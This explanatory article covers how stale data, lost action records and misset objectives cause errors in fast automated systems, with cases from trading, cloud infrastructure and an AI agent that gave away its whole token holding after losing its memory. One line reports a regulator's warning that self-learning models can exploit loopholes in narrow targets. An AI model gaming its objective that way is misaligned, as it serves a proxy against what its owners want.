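# Outdated Information and Wrongly Set Objectives as Causes of Error in High-Speed Automated Decisions

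## What does a high-speed decision system need to know, and what can be wrong with it?

A high-speed decision system is a computer system that repeatedly decides and acts faster than a person can review each action. Trading programs on stock exchanges, fraud filters for card payments, defences against attacks on websites and the software in automated cars are all examples. So are many AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software and acting on what it returns. Some of these systems follow rules that a programmer wrote, and others use a model trained on data.

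A high-speed decision system can do harm even when every component works as its builders intended. It may act on information that was right a moment ago but no longer is, lack information it needs, or pursue a goal that its owners set wrongly. Each action then looks ordinary, and the harm grows until somebody notices.

Research on AI risk has described the problem in general terms. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 50 sources of large-scale risk drawn from a review of 86 papers. One entry, "High-speed AI operations", says that the speed of AI systems in competitive environments can lead to "errors that are difficult to detect and correct in time". Separate entries cover objectives that diverge from human intentions, limited human oversight, and trading that makes markets more volatile. Uuk and colleagues catalogued other authors'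 claims without judging how plausible they were. Their entry on speed is one sentence long and does not explain how the errors arise.

### The decision loop

All high-speed decision systems run the same basic loop. In an invented example, a program's owner wants to sell 10,000 shares. A single large order would push the price down, so the program sells 500 shares at a time, ten times a second, as long as the price is at least €49.50. Each pass through the loop has five steps.

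1. Observe: the program reads the latest price from the exchange's data feed, say €50.00.
2. Assemble the context: it combines that price with the size of the task and with its own record of past sales, say 2,000 shares.
3. Choose by the objective: the price is above the floor and 8,000 shares remain, so the rule calls for another sale of 500.
4. Act: it sends the order, and the exchange matches it with the best available buyer.
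5. Record the result: the exchange confirms the sale, and the program raises its record to 2,500.

If all goes well, the program finishes after twenty orders and two seconds.

Context here means everything the system takes as true when it decides: data feeds, stored settings, memory, documents and the record of its own past actions. The objective is what the system is set to achieve, whether its owners express that as a rule, a number to maximise, a training reward or an instruction in words. The price of €50.00 is part of the context, while the floor of €49.50 is part of the objective because it expresses what the owner wants.

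Language-model agents have the same parts. In *MemArbiter* (2026), a paper on agent memory, the model chooses each action based on its fixed instructions, the goal, the current observation, and whatever the memory module has selected for the prompt. The result of the action then goes back into memory. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates a belief state, which holds what the agent currently takes to be true about the task, from a preference model, which ranks the possible outcomes.

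### Three ways to sell the shares wrongly

Suppose the data feed freezes at €50.00 while the market falls to €48.80. On every pass, the system reads a price above the owner's floor of €49.50, so it sends all twenty orders, and buyers pay at most €48.80 a share. In two seconds, the owner has sold 10,000 shares at least 70 cents below the floor, a shortfall of at least €7,000.

Now suppose the feed works but the confirmations never reach the program's record, so its count of shares sold stays at zero. On every pass, the program calculates that 10,000 shares are left to sell. It sells 5,000 a second for as long as the price stays above the floor, and after a minute it has sold 300,000, thirty times what the owner asked for. A similar fault ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

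In the third case all the data are correct, but the owner has told the program to sell fast without setting a price floor. If each piece sold lowers the price by ten cents, the program would have sold six pieces with the floor in place, at €50.00 down to €49.50, and then stopped. Without the floor, it also sells the other fourteen, at €49.40 down to €48.10. A far larger sell order with no price limit contributed to the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

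The third program has a misconfigured objective, one that differs from what its owner wants because of a wrong target, a missing condition, a wrong unit or an outdated setting. Its target is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The owner wanted to sell the shares on acceptable terms, but the program had a target for speed. Programs need proxies because they can only work with what they can measure, and a proxy does no harm while it moves together with what it stands for.

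### Age and staleness

Information is stale if it was correct when recorded but no longer matches the world. Old information isn't necessarily stale, since a company's name from last year's file is probably still right, while a share price from one second ago may not be. The useful measure is age, the time between when the information was last checked and when an action based on it takes effect.

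Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, split this age into two gaps:

age at action = (time of decision − time of last check) + (time of action − time of decision)

One example is an assistant that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces works that will cut power to that district from 19:50. The choice was right at 13:05 and wrong at 20:30. Fresher data at 13:05 would not have helped, because the error arose in the second gap, between the decision and the dinner. In the share program, the frozen feed lengthens the first gap, between the data and the decision, while the time from decision to order stays very short.

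*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through screenshots. It defines a validity score *v*(action, screen), which is 1 if the action makes sense on that screen and 0 otherwise. An action is stale when *v* is 1 for the screen the agent saw but 0 for the screen the click lands on. This can happen because a button has moved or a dialog box has opened over it. The definition excludes actions that were wrong from the start.

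### Why a sound system carries out the wrong action

The right action depends on the actual state of the world, *s*, and what the owners want, *U*. It is the action that maximizes *U*(action, *s*). The system has neither *s* nor *U*, so it works from a context *c* and an objective *u*, and searches for the action that maximizes *u*(action, *c*). If *c* matches *s* and *u* matches *U* in the respects that matter, this is also the right action. Otherwise, a better search only brings the system closer to the best action for the wrong facts or the wrong goal.

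Correct computation therefore offers little protection against these errors. In the frozen-feed case, the program compares the price with the floor correctly, subtracts correctly and sends a well-formed order. Its safety check also passes because it reads the same frozen price. The exchange receives a valid order from an authorised firm and has no reason to refuse it. The failure is silent because the system keeps running and its outputs look valid.

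A second system can't correct errors caused by old data if its own data are equally old. Engineers of satellite and sensor networks track how fresh their data are with a measure called "Age of Information", and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies the same concern to groups of AI agents. Several agents can agree because they all hold old observations, and a supervisor that looks only for agreement may take this for confirmation.

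### How fast the decisions come

A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button in response to an expected signal, and a driver often needs more than a second to brake for an unexpected hazard. Reviewing a decision takes longer than reacting, from several seconds to many minutes, because the reviewer has to read the decision, look up the facts behind it and form a judgement.

Electronic trading leaves people the least time to intervene. According to *FinHardBench* (2026), a trading system decodes incoming market data, rebuilds the list of open orders, computes a signal, runs a risk check and sends its order, all within microseconds (millionths of a second). *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports a record of 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between the last bit of market data needed for the decision and the first bit of the order.

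Competition drives these numbers. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied nine weeks of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange in 2015. It found about one race a minute for each of the largest stocks. In these races, some firms tried to trade against a stale quote (a standing offer at an out-of-date price) while others tried to cancel their own stale quotes in time. The winner typically led by 5 to 10 microseconds. A firm that double-checked every price would lose almost all such races, and this is presumably the sort of pressure Uuk and colleagues mean by "competitive environments" in their entry.

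Card payments allow more time, though not enough for a person to decide. Visa's chief risk officer, Fabara (2026), writes in *Security at network scale* that the company's system scores payments against more than 400 risk factors within milliseconds. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a fraud model at the payment company Ant International, where the whole decision must finish within 250 milliseconds. Fetching the payment histories typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and running the model takes about 47. One input, a numerical summary of the user's links to other parties, comes from an earlier offline run, so part of the context is already somewhat old when the decision begins.

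Denial-of-service attacks flood a website with traffic until it fails. According to Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works*, filters against them act immediately or within about three seconds on average. In its threat report for the third quarter of the year, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million network-level attacks, one every 0.44 seconds, and 96% of them ended in under ten minutes. Reviewing each attack for thirty seconds would take about 69 people working without a break. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) mentions record-breaking attacks that lasted 35 seconds and concludes that people have no practical opportunity to intervene. Cloudflare has an interest in that conclusion because it sells automatic protection, but the attack durations support it.

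Published run times for automated driving can understate how old the data are when the vehicle acts. The planner in *GridDriver* (2026) takes 32.7 milliseconds, on sensor data that arrive ten times a second, but the age of the data also includes the time taken before and after planning. In tests on a real vehicle in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), one driving model took a median of 1.50 seconds from the newest camera frame to the finished plan. This missed a 1.2-second deadline that the model's median run time had met when the vehicle was parked. How much delay a car can tolerate depends on its design. For the simulated cars in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), at least nine routes in ten succeeded with added delays of up to 100 milliseconds. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 milliseconds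 fewer than one route in ten succeeded.

AI agents are the slowest of the group. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action across ten desktop tasks, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A person could follow one such agent step by step, but someone overseeing twenty, each acting every ten seconds, would face a new action every half second on average. The delay also creates a risk of error, because the screen can change between the screenshot and the click.

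### Bad reasoning, attacks and crashes

A model may also have the right facts and the right goal and still draw the wrong conclusion, a failure that can look the same from outside but needs a different remedy. *ACCORD* (2026) distinguishes this from missing information in a small sample of 30 failed runs of a GPT-5-mini agent on each of two benchmarks. In 8 of the 30 runs on one benchmark and 11 of the 30 on the other, the agent acted without ever obtaining the information it needed. The rest included runs in which the information was there but the agent overlooked it. A model that reasons better should help with overlooked facts, but it cannot subtract sales that nobody recorded. The two kinds of failure overlap somewhat, since in some runs the agent lacked information only because it had assumed what a file contained and never opened it.

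Someone can attack the system by deliberately feeding it false data. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, lists such "poisoned data" as a separate risk in *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026). The system treats a forged price the same way as a frozen one. But an attacker, unlike a broken feed, can pick the worst moment and adapt to the defences.

A crash is the easiest of these failures to notice, because the system stops. It is harder to notice when only part of the system crashes. If the data feed crashes, for example, the trading program may keep running on the last price it received and show no sign of a fault.

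### Why evidence from rule-based programs carries over

Much of the evidence on these faults comes from rule-based programs, especially in trading, many of which contained no AI in today's sense. Their decision loop still has the same structure as that of learned systems, and often the code is the same. AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023) draws on a 2022 survey of Dutch high-frequency trading firms, a sample that does not represent the whole industry. At these firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for shares and futures had a learned component, and its only job was almost always to predict a price.

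The regulator illustrates this with a program that sends a buy order whenever it predicts a higher price one second ahead. In the older version, traders write the prediction rule by hand, so that a price that has risen by more than 1% in the past ten seconds is predicted to keep rising. In the newer version, a statistical model with 1,000 inputs makes the prediction. Both versions use the same line of code to send the order and depend on the feed in the same way. Ant International's fraud system is built similarly, with a learned score going into a set of rules that produce the decision.

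The parallel is weaker when a model chooses the action itself. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, so its programmers do not know in advance what it will do. The AFM found no such trading algorithms in use at the firms it surveyed, though most of the firms thought the technique promising. In its 2026 report, the AFM warned that self-learning models can find loopholes when their targets are too narrow. A hand-written instruction such as "sell 500 shares" does not carry this risk.

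An empty sales record or a missing price floor can therefore mislead either kind of system. But the two kinds may respond differently to a strange input. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out what it will do with a price that has not changed for a minute, whereas they would have to test a model that takes a thousand inputs. A language model might flag the unchanged price, while a rule-based program will do so only if someone wrote that check.

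## How does outdated information turn into a wrong action?

A frozen feed is an extreme case. More often the data are a few milliseconds or seconds old and usually still right, so a system can act on them many times before they cause an error. How often this happens depends on how old the information is when the action takes effect and how fast the underlying fact changes.

### The freshness ceiling

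Suppose a fact changes at random moments, λ times a second on average. Over a very short time dt, the chance of a change is λ·dt. Divide a longer time t into n short pieces, and the fact survives all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)^n. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches

P(the fact still holds after time t) = e^(−λt)

Merimi and colleagues apply this to the two gaps that make up the age of information. They call the one before the decision the freshness gap and the one after it the execution gap. The probabilities multiply:

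P(the fact holds at action) = e^(−λ × freshness gap) × e^(−λ × execution gap)

Better data can shrink only the freshness gap. If the system checks the fact at the moment it decides, the first factor becomes 1 and the second is unchanged. The probability can therefore never exceed e^(−λ × execution gap), a limit that Merimi and colleagues call the freshness ceiling. Only news that arrives after the decision, while there is still time to change course, can help further. In their simulated tests with language models, decisions that later news had made wrong stayed wrong when the model never received that news.

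Suppose a fact changes every 10 seconds on average, so that λ = 0.1 per second. If the information is 50 milliseconds old when the system acts, λt = 0.005 and the fact is wrong with probability 1 − e^(−0.005), or 0.5%. That risk would hardly matter to a person looking up a price once, but a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would act on a wrong fact 5 times a second on average. If the information is 2 seconds old, λt = 0.2, the probability rises to 18%, and the system acts on a wrong fact about 181 times a second.

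The errors also come in runs. With 50-millisecond-old data, the next 50 decisions after each change rely on outdated information, and then the errors stop until the next change. With 2-second-old data, a run lasts about 2,000 decisions.

How much fresher data helps depends heavily on how much of the 2-second delay comes before the decision. If 0.05 seconds pass before the decision and the execution gap after it is 1.95 seconds, perfectly fresh data would lower the error rate only from 18.1% to 17.7%. Cutting the execution gap to 0.05 seconds would lower it to 1%.

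Many decisions rest on more than one fact. If the facts change independently, the rates at which they change add up. A decision that needs ten facts, each changing every 10 seconds on average, rests on at least one wrong fact 4.9% of the time when the data are 50 milliseconds old.

The formula assumes a constant rate of change, but Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that real facts change in bursts. A share price may stay the same all afternoon and then move twice a second after an announcement. During that burst, a price that is 50 milliseconds old is wrong 9.5% of the time, so a long-run average understates the risk when the most is at stake. However, a wrong fact does not always produce a wrong action. If a price has fallen from €50.00 to €49.90, a program with a minimum sale price of €49.50 is still right to sell.

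### Why faster reaction can make delay worse

So far each decision has stood alone. Many systems instead correct the same quantity over and over, and then an outdated reading also distorts the corrections that follow. Let x be the error that a system is trying to remove, for example a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The system sees the error as it was τ seconds ago and corrects in proportion to it:

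x'(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

Here x'(t) is the rate at which the error changes, and k is the strength of the correction per second. Without delay, a larger k always removes the error sooner, but with a delay of τ seconds, the error dies out only if kτ is below π/2, about 1.57.

The limit is the point at which the car would swing from side to side forever. Substituting x(t) = sin(ωt) into the equation gives ω·cos(ωt) on the left and −k·sin(ωt − ωτ) on the right. A sine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a negative cosine, so the two sides match if ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, which gives kτ = π/2. Swings die out when corrections are small and the delay is short, and kτ = π/2 is the first value at which a steady swing is possible, so the car is stable at all smaller values. Just above this value, the swings grow.

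Suppose the car has been driving 1 metre to the right of the centre, and its data are half a second old. With k = 2, it steers back at 2 metres per second and reaches the centre after half a second. At that moment its data still show an error of 1 metre, so it keeps steering left and ends up half a metre to the left of the centre. With k = 4, it reaches the centre in half the time and overshoots much further.

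| | k = 2, kτ = 1 | k = 4, kτ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 m right | 1.00 m right |
| First overshoot | 0.50 m left, after 1.0 s | 1.50 m left, after 0.75 s |
| Second overshoot | 0.24 m right, after 2.2 s | 2.08 m right, after 1.7 s |
| Third overshoot | 0.11 m left, after 3.3 s | 2.87 m left, after 2.6 s |

Every correction in the right-hand column is correct for the position in the car's data. With a delay of half a second, the car can use a k of at most 3.14. To use k = 4 safely, its builders would have to reduce the delay to below 0.39 seconds.

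Real vehicles are far more complicated than this equation, but the simulated cars described in the previous section also began to fail sharply once the delay passed a threshold.

### Checking first and acting later

A system can guard against outdated data by checking, just before it acts, that they are still current. But the result of the check can also become outdated if the action comes late. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

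Outdated information caused one of the largest cloud outages of recent years. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disrupted services in its Northern Virginia region for more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. The software followed fixed rules, and the summary mentions no learned model.

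A program called the Planner regularly made a new plan listing the servers that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans. They ran independently in separate locations so that if one failed, the others could continue. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in place. It then worked through a list of endpoints (the addresses customers use to reach the service), normally in very little time.

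That night, the events ran as follows:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found it to be newer, and began. It then met unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor picked up one of the newer plans, applied it quickly to every endpoint, and started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been right when it made it and was now out of date.
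5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was by then the active one. This removed every address for the endpoint, and the leftover state blocked all the Enactors from applying further plans.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, nothing could open a new connection to DynamoDB through that endpoint. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the address records as the cause and restored them at 2:25 a.m. Some customers waited up to another 15 minutes, until their own systems discarded the outdated records.

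In terms of the freshness ceiling, the delayed Enactor had almost no freshness gap, since it checked just before it started. The harm came from the execution gap, which was normally tiny and which nobody had limited. Each update was a single transaction, which guaranteed that an endpoint received one complete plan but not that the plan was the latest. The usual remedy is to make the check part of the write, so that the update goes through only if the plan in place is still older at that moment. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

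AWS also describes timing problems during the recovery. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and has to renew it every few minutes. So many leases expired during the outage that, when the database returned, attempts to re-establish them timed out before finishing. Each failure added more work to the queue, and the system made no progress until engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted the machines that managed the leases.

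Later that morning, automatic health checks began testing new servers whose network settings had not fully arrived. The checks alternated between failing and passing, so the system kept removing healthy equipment from service and putting it back. Engineers stopped this by turning off part of the automatic response. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer (a device that spreads traffic over servers) can remove when such checks fail. This remedy is similar to lowering k, although the cause was different from that of the car's swerving.

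### Stale quotes on the London Stock Exchange

Financial markets provide the best measurements of what old information costs, because every trade has a price and a time. A market maker is a firm that posts standing offers to buy and sell. Each offer is a decision that takes effect when somebody accepts it, and news can make it stale before then.

The formula above assumes that the timing of an action is unrelated to the timing of a change. But other traders decide when to accept a standing offer, and fast traders accept it because its price has just become wrong. The brief periods when an offer is out of date can therefore cause a large share of its owner's losses, even if they add up to a tiny fraction of the day.

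The London study by Aquilina and colleagues shows how strong this effect is, using about 2.2 billion messages on the shares of 350 large companies. Unlike ordinary market data, these messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which show who arrived too late. The study counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel in the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The attempts also had to fall within a window, averaging about 200 microseconds, that was too short for the second participant to have been reacting to the first.

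The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had about one race a minute, or 537 a day. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than two groups of them a day would have been close enough together to look like a race. The races lasted a combined 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of trading volume. Traders trying to take the stale offer won about 90% of the races, and owners trying to cancel it won about 10%.

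The average race was worth about £2, or half a tick (the smallest amount by which a price can move), and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races. But together, race profits came to 0.42 basis points (0.0042%) of all trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would lower investors' cost of trading by 17%. They put the sums at stake at about £60 million a year in the UK and around $5 billion worldwide. They extrapolated the global figure from one exchange, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other definitions of a race.

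### Who bears the cost

The trading firms' association, FIA EPTA (2020), disputed almost all of this in *FCA Occasional Paper “Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading ‘Arms Race’”*, its reply to the first version of the study on behalf of 28 firms that trade with their own money. It pointed out that in most races nobody tried to cancel the offer, and argued that the owner may have been content to trade. Counting only races with an attempted cancellation would remove about 70% of them and reduce the UK total to about £13.5 million a year. Also shortening the window to 50 microseconds would leave £3.1 million. The association also objected that the data were from 2015 and that the exchange had since changed its systems, which made some races impossible.

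The missing cancellations are weak evidence that owners were content. A slow owner may not have noticed the news before the race was over, as one would expect if stale information is the problem. Aquilina and colleagues show that slow firms can rationally post offers and lose every race, as long as the gap between their buying and selling prices covers the loss. The objections to the age of the data and to the global estimate are stronger, since data from one exchange in one autumn can't establish what happens elsewhere or today.

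The money made in a race comes from the owner of the stale offer. Participants outside the six most successful firms owned 58% of the offers taken in races, measured by volume, and in 48% of race volume a top-six firm traded against one of these outsiders. FIA EPTA also argued that ordinary investors are unaffected because the same few firms win and lose most races. The top six did win 82% of the races and lose 87%, but a "loser" in these figures is a firm whose attempt arrived too late and which therefore lost only an opportunity.

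The outsiders are not necessarily pension funds or private savers because, as the association noted, the study did not separate the orders of institutions and private investors from those of other traders. Investors may still pay indirectly if market makers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover expected losses. The research review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this outcome as likely, with every firm having to pay for speed and the profits from stale offers ending up in the prices that investors pay. FIA EPTA doubted that prices would improve if the races stopped, because the measured effect is much smaller than one tick and market makers might keep the difference.

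Newer data have not settled the argument. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago futures exchange CME, finds orders arriving within microseconds of each other and gives races as the leading explanation. But the exchange's public feed leaves out failed attempts, so outsiders cannot confirm this. Neither side's totals include the wider effects of fast trading, which seem to be mixed. *The speed premium* (Aquilina, Ibikunle and colleagues, 2025) finds that fast trading makes raising money cheaper for companies with the most heavily traded shares and more expensive for those whose shares usually move little with the market.

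### Old prices in dark pools

Dark pools allow a more direct measurement of how old information was than the London races do. These are trading venues that hide all orders and take their prices from a public exchange, usually the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. When the public price moves, the pool keeps completing trades at the old midpoint until it receives the update. Foley and Ruf distinguish two causes of this lag: the time computers take to process the data and the time the data take to travel between buildings.

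In *Sharks in the Dark*, Aquilina, Foley and colleagues (2023) examined 114 UK shares over five separate weeks in 2014 and 2015. They counted a dark trade as stale if the most recent public midpoint matching its price had ended at least 2 milliseconds before the trade. By this test, 3.94% of trades were stale. The true share is probably higher, because fast traders can exploit delays of less than half a millisecond. The Trade's *FCA estimates 3.5% of trades in dark pools reference ‘stale’ prices* reports a share of 11.5% for one pool on peak days.

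High-frequency trading firms gained from 96% of the stale trades they took part in, and from 99% when the old price lay outside the current range of public offers. They initiated 83% of stale trades, compared with 44% of other trades. Other participants placed 91% of the orders on the receiving side of stale trades. Many of these participants had paid to place their computers next to the exchange's, which helped them only a little.

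The delays grew when the market was busy. Days with more message traffic had more stale trades, and most of this effect came from the busiest fifth of days. Aquilina and colleagues also found that a trade was more likely to be stale if there was a rush of messages about other shares in the 10 milliseconds before it, while a rush in the 10 milliseconds after it made no difference. This suggests that the traffic was slowing the systems down. The two quantities in the freshness formula, the speed of price changes and the age of the data, can therefore rise together.

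The losses were modest, averaging 2.36 basis points per stale trade and totalling an estimated £4.2 million across all UK dark pools in 2014. An earlier version of the work, *Asymmetries in Dark Pool Reference Prices* by Aquilina, Foley and colleagues, described the economic impact as small and noted that the pools usually give investors a better price than the public market.

Some trading venues have reduced the problem without making their data fresher. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but updates the prices of certain hidden orders immediately, which protects those orders when their prices are less than 350 microseconds out of date. The London venue Turquoise introduced a feature that matches dark orders at random times, so a fast trader cannot count on reaching an old price before it changes. *Sharks in the Dark* found that this feature protected the owners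 of waiting orders. A limit on the maximum age of data instead stops a system from acting when its data is too old.

Automated trading pools on blockchains set a price by formula from the assets that people have deposited. When the price changes on other markets, the pool's price stays the same until somebody trades against it. Depositors lose money on that trade because the pool's price is outdated. *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026) explains that a depositor can avoid the loss by withdrawing in time, but the remaining depositors then bear it. If the withdrawal and the trade are waiting for the same block (the batch in which a blockchain processes transactions), the chain's ordering rule determines which comes first.

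Ethereum, a large blockchain, adds a block every twelve seconds. *How Much Screening Buys a Second* (2026) reviews research finding that more frequent blocks reduce depositors' losses. It also cites a model of ordinary exchanges in which extra speed lets market makers replace stale offers sooner but removes some of the protection they get from other traders' queued orders. A faster exchange can therefore make trading more expensive when news is frequent and ordinary traders are few.

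## What happens when a system loses track of its own actions?

The trading systems described so far acted on outdated facts about the outside world. A high-speed decision system can also lose track of its own actions. The hypothetical share-selling program, for example, kept selling long after it had filled its owner's order because its sales record stayed at zero. A fault of this kind cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. In 2026, a gap in an AI agent's record of its holdings led it to give away tokens with a paper value of several hundred thousand dollars.

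### Knight Capital's missing count

Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC, the US securities regulator, set out its findings on what went wrong in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of it.

The fault lay in a router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. The SEC describes ordinary program code and mentions no learned model. The fault built up over nine years:

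1. SMARS once had a function called Power Peg. As the exchanges executed its child orders, a counter added up the shares, and Power Peg stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight gave up Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
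3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for private investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on eight servers. A technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody did.

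The same flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth sent child orders for every parent order without stopping. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it about $170,000 for every second the fault had lasted. The fault also affected other investors,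 because in 37 of the stocks the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

It took several mistakes together to cause this, but the loss was so large because the count was missing. With a working counter, the eighth server would still have run the wrong function, but it would presumably have stopped after filling the 212 orders.

### The warnings and the repair

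From about 8:01 a.m., some orders for early trading caused an internal system to send automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Nobody used them to find the fault after the market opened either.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent orders. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions passed that sum in less than a second. Because the account also held trades from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool showed no limits and raised no alarms, and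 its figures lagged on busy days, so staff were also working from outdated information.

SMARS kept trading while the technicians looked for the cause. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a fault, but here it restored the faulty version, which still contained Power Peg. Further customer orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

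According to the SEC, either a retest of Power Peg in 2005 or a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. The regulator also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a comparison can catch an error even if nobody predicted its cause. The SEC fined Knight under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders.

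Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out automatic price quotes based on it on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said that brokers must ask of every component what would happen if it malfunctioned.

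### Lobstar Wilde's missing balance

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent that Nick Pash, an OpenAI employee, built with the agent framework OpenClaw. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, describes what happened to it in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. In February 2026 he gave the agent an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency. Strangers then created a token named after it, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

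OpenClaw stores an agent's information in three layers. The first is the conversation, a record of messages and tool results that the model reads each time it responds. The second is a set of files on disk containing the agent's notes on its identity, tools and past. OpenClaw adds these files to the prompt at the start of each session. The third is a search index over the files. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then condenses the older messages into a summary, a step called compaction.

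On Sunday 22 February, Pash found that the agent had been inactive for more than six hours. The conversation contained a tool call with a name over 200 characters long, and the model's provider rejected every request that included it. Compaction also failed because the model has to write the summary. Pash had to start a new session. The files and the index survived, but the agent had never written its token holdings to a file, so the new session had no record of them.

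Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it picked up the habit of giving tokens to beggars, but it did not learn that it already owned 52 million LOBSTAR tokens. Soon afterwards a user on X asked for 4 SOL (about $320), the currency of the Solana blockchain, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance. It mistook the 52 million tokens it found for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

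Pash's account is unclear about what the agent read. He writes in one place that it read its Telegram chats with him, and in another that it read the session logs. The logs may well have contained an earlier balance, in which case the agent overlooked it, but the chats may not have. Better reading would have helped only if the balance was in what the agent read. Either way, the agent acted without knowing what it had held before the purchase.

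### What the tokens were worth, and other explanations

The reported loss depends on how one values the tokens. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, cites a screenshot that valued the transfer at $441,788, while the agent posted that it had given away "a quarter million dollars". ForkLog also puts the value at about $250,000. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. The higher figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, a price nobody can get when selling 5% of the supply in a thin market. A slower sale might still have brought in more than $40,000.

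The agent sent its entire holding, which is what would have happened if Pash's explanation is right. One alternative explanation was that the agent had misread raw data from another program and put the decimal point in the wrong place. This is plausible, because at the reported values $300 would have bought roughly 36,000 to 64,000 tokens, about a thousandth of what the agent sent. But a decimal error would have matched the agent's entire holding only by coincidence.

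Some users on X suspected a publicity stunt, and Godbole notes that the token's price rose 32% in a day. Pash's account can't settle whether it was one, because he had a stake in the project and the attention brought in trading fees. He writes that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

### Comparing the balance before and after

The agent needed to know how many tokens it had bought:

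bought = balance after − balance before

The system had the balance after the purchase and treated the balance before it as zero. One extra reading, taken before the purchase and subtracted from the later one, would have given the right amount to send. If the system had bought 40,000 tokens, for example, the balance would have risen from 52,000,000 to 52,040,000. A rough check against the price would also have worked, because $300 cannot buy tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

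At Knight, the same check would have subtracted the number of shares each customer had ordered from the number traded for that customer. The number ordered was fixed, so any excess was an error. SMARS was hand-written and Lobstar Wilde used a language model, but the check would have been much the same for both.

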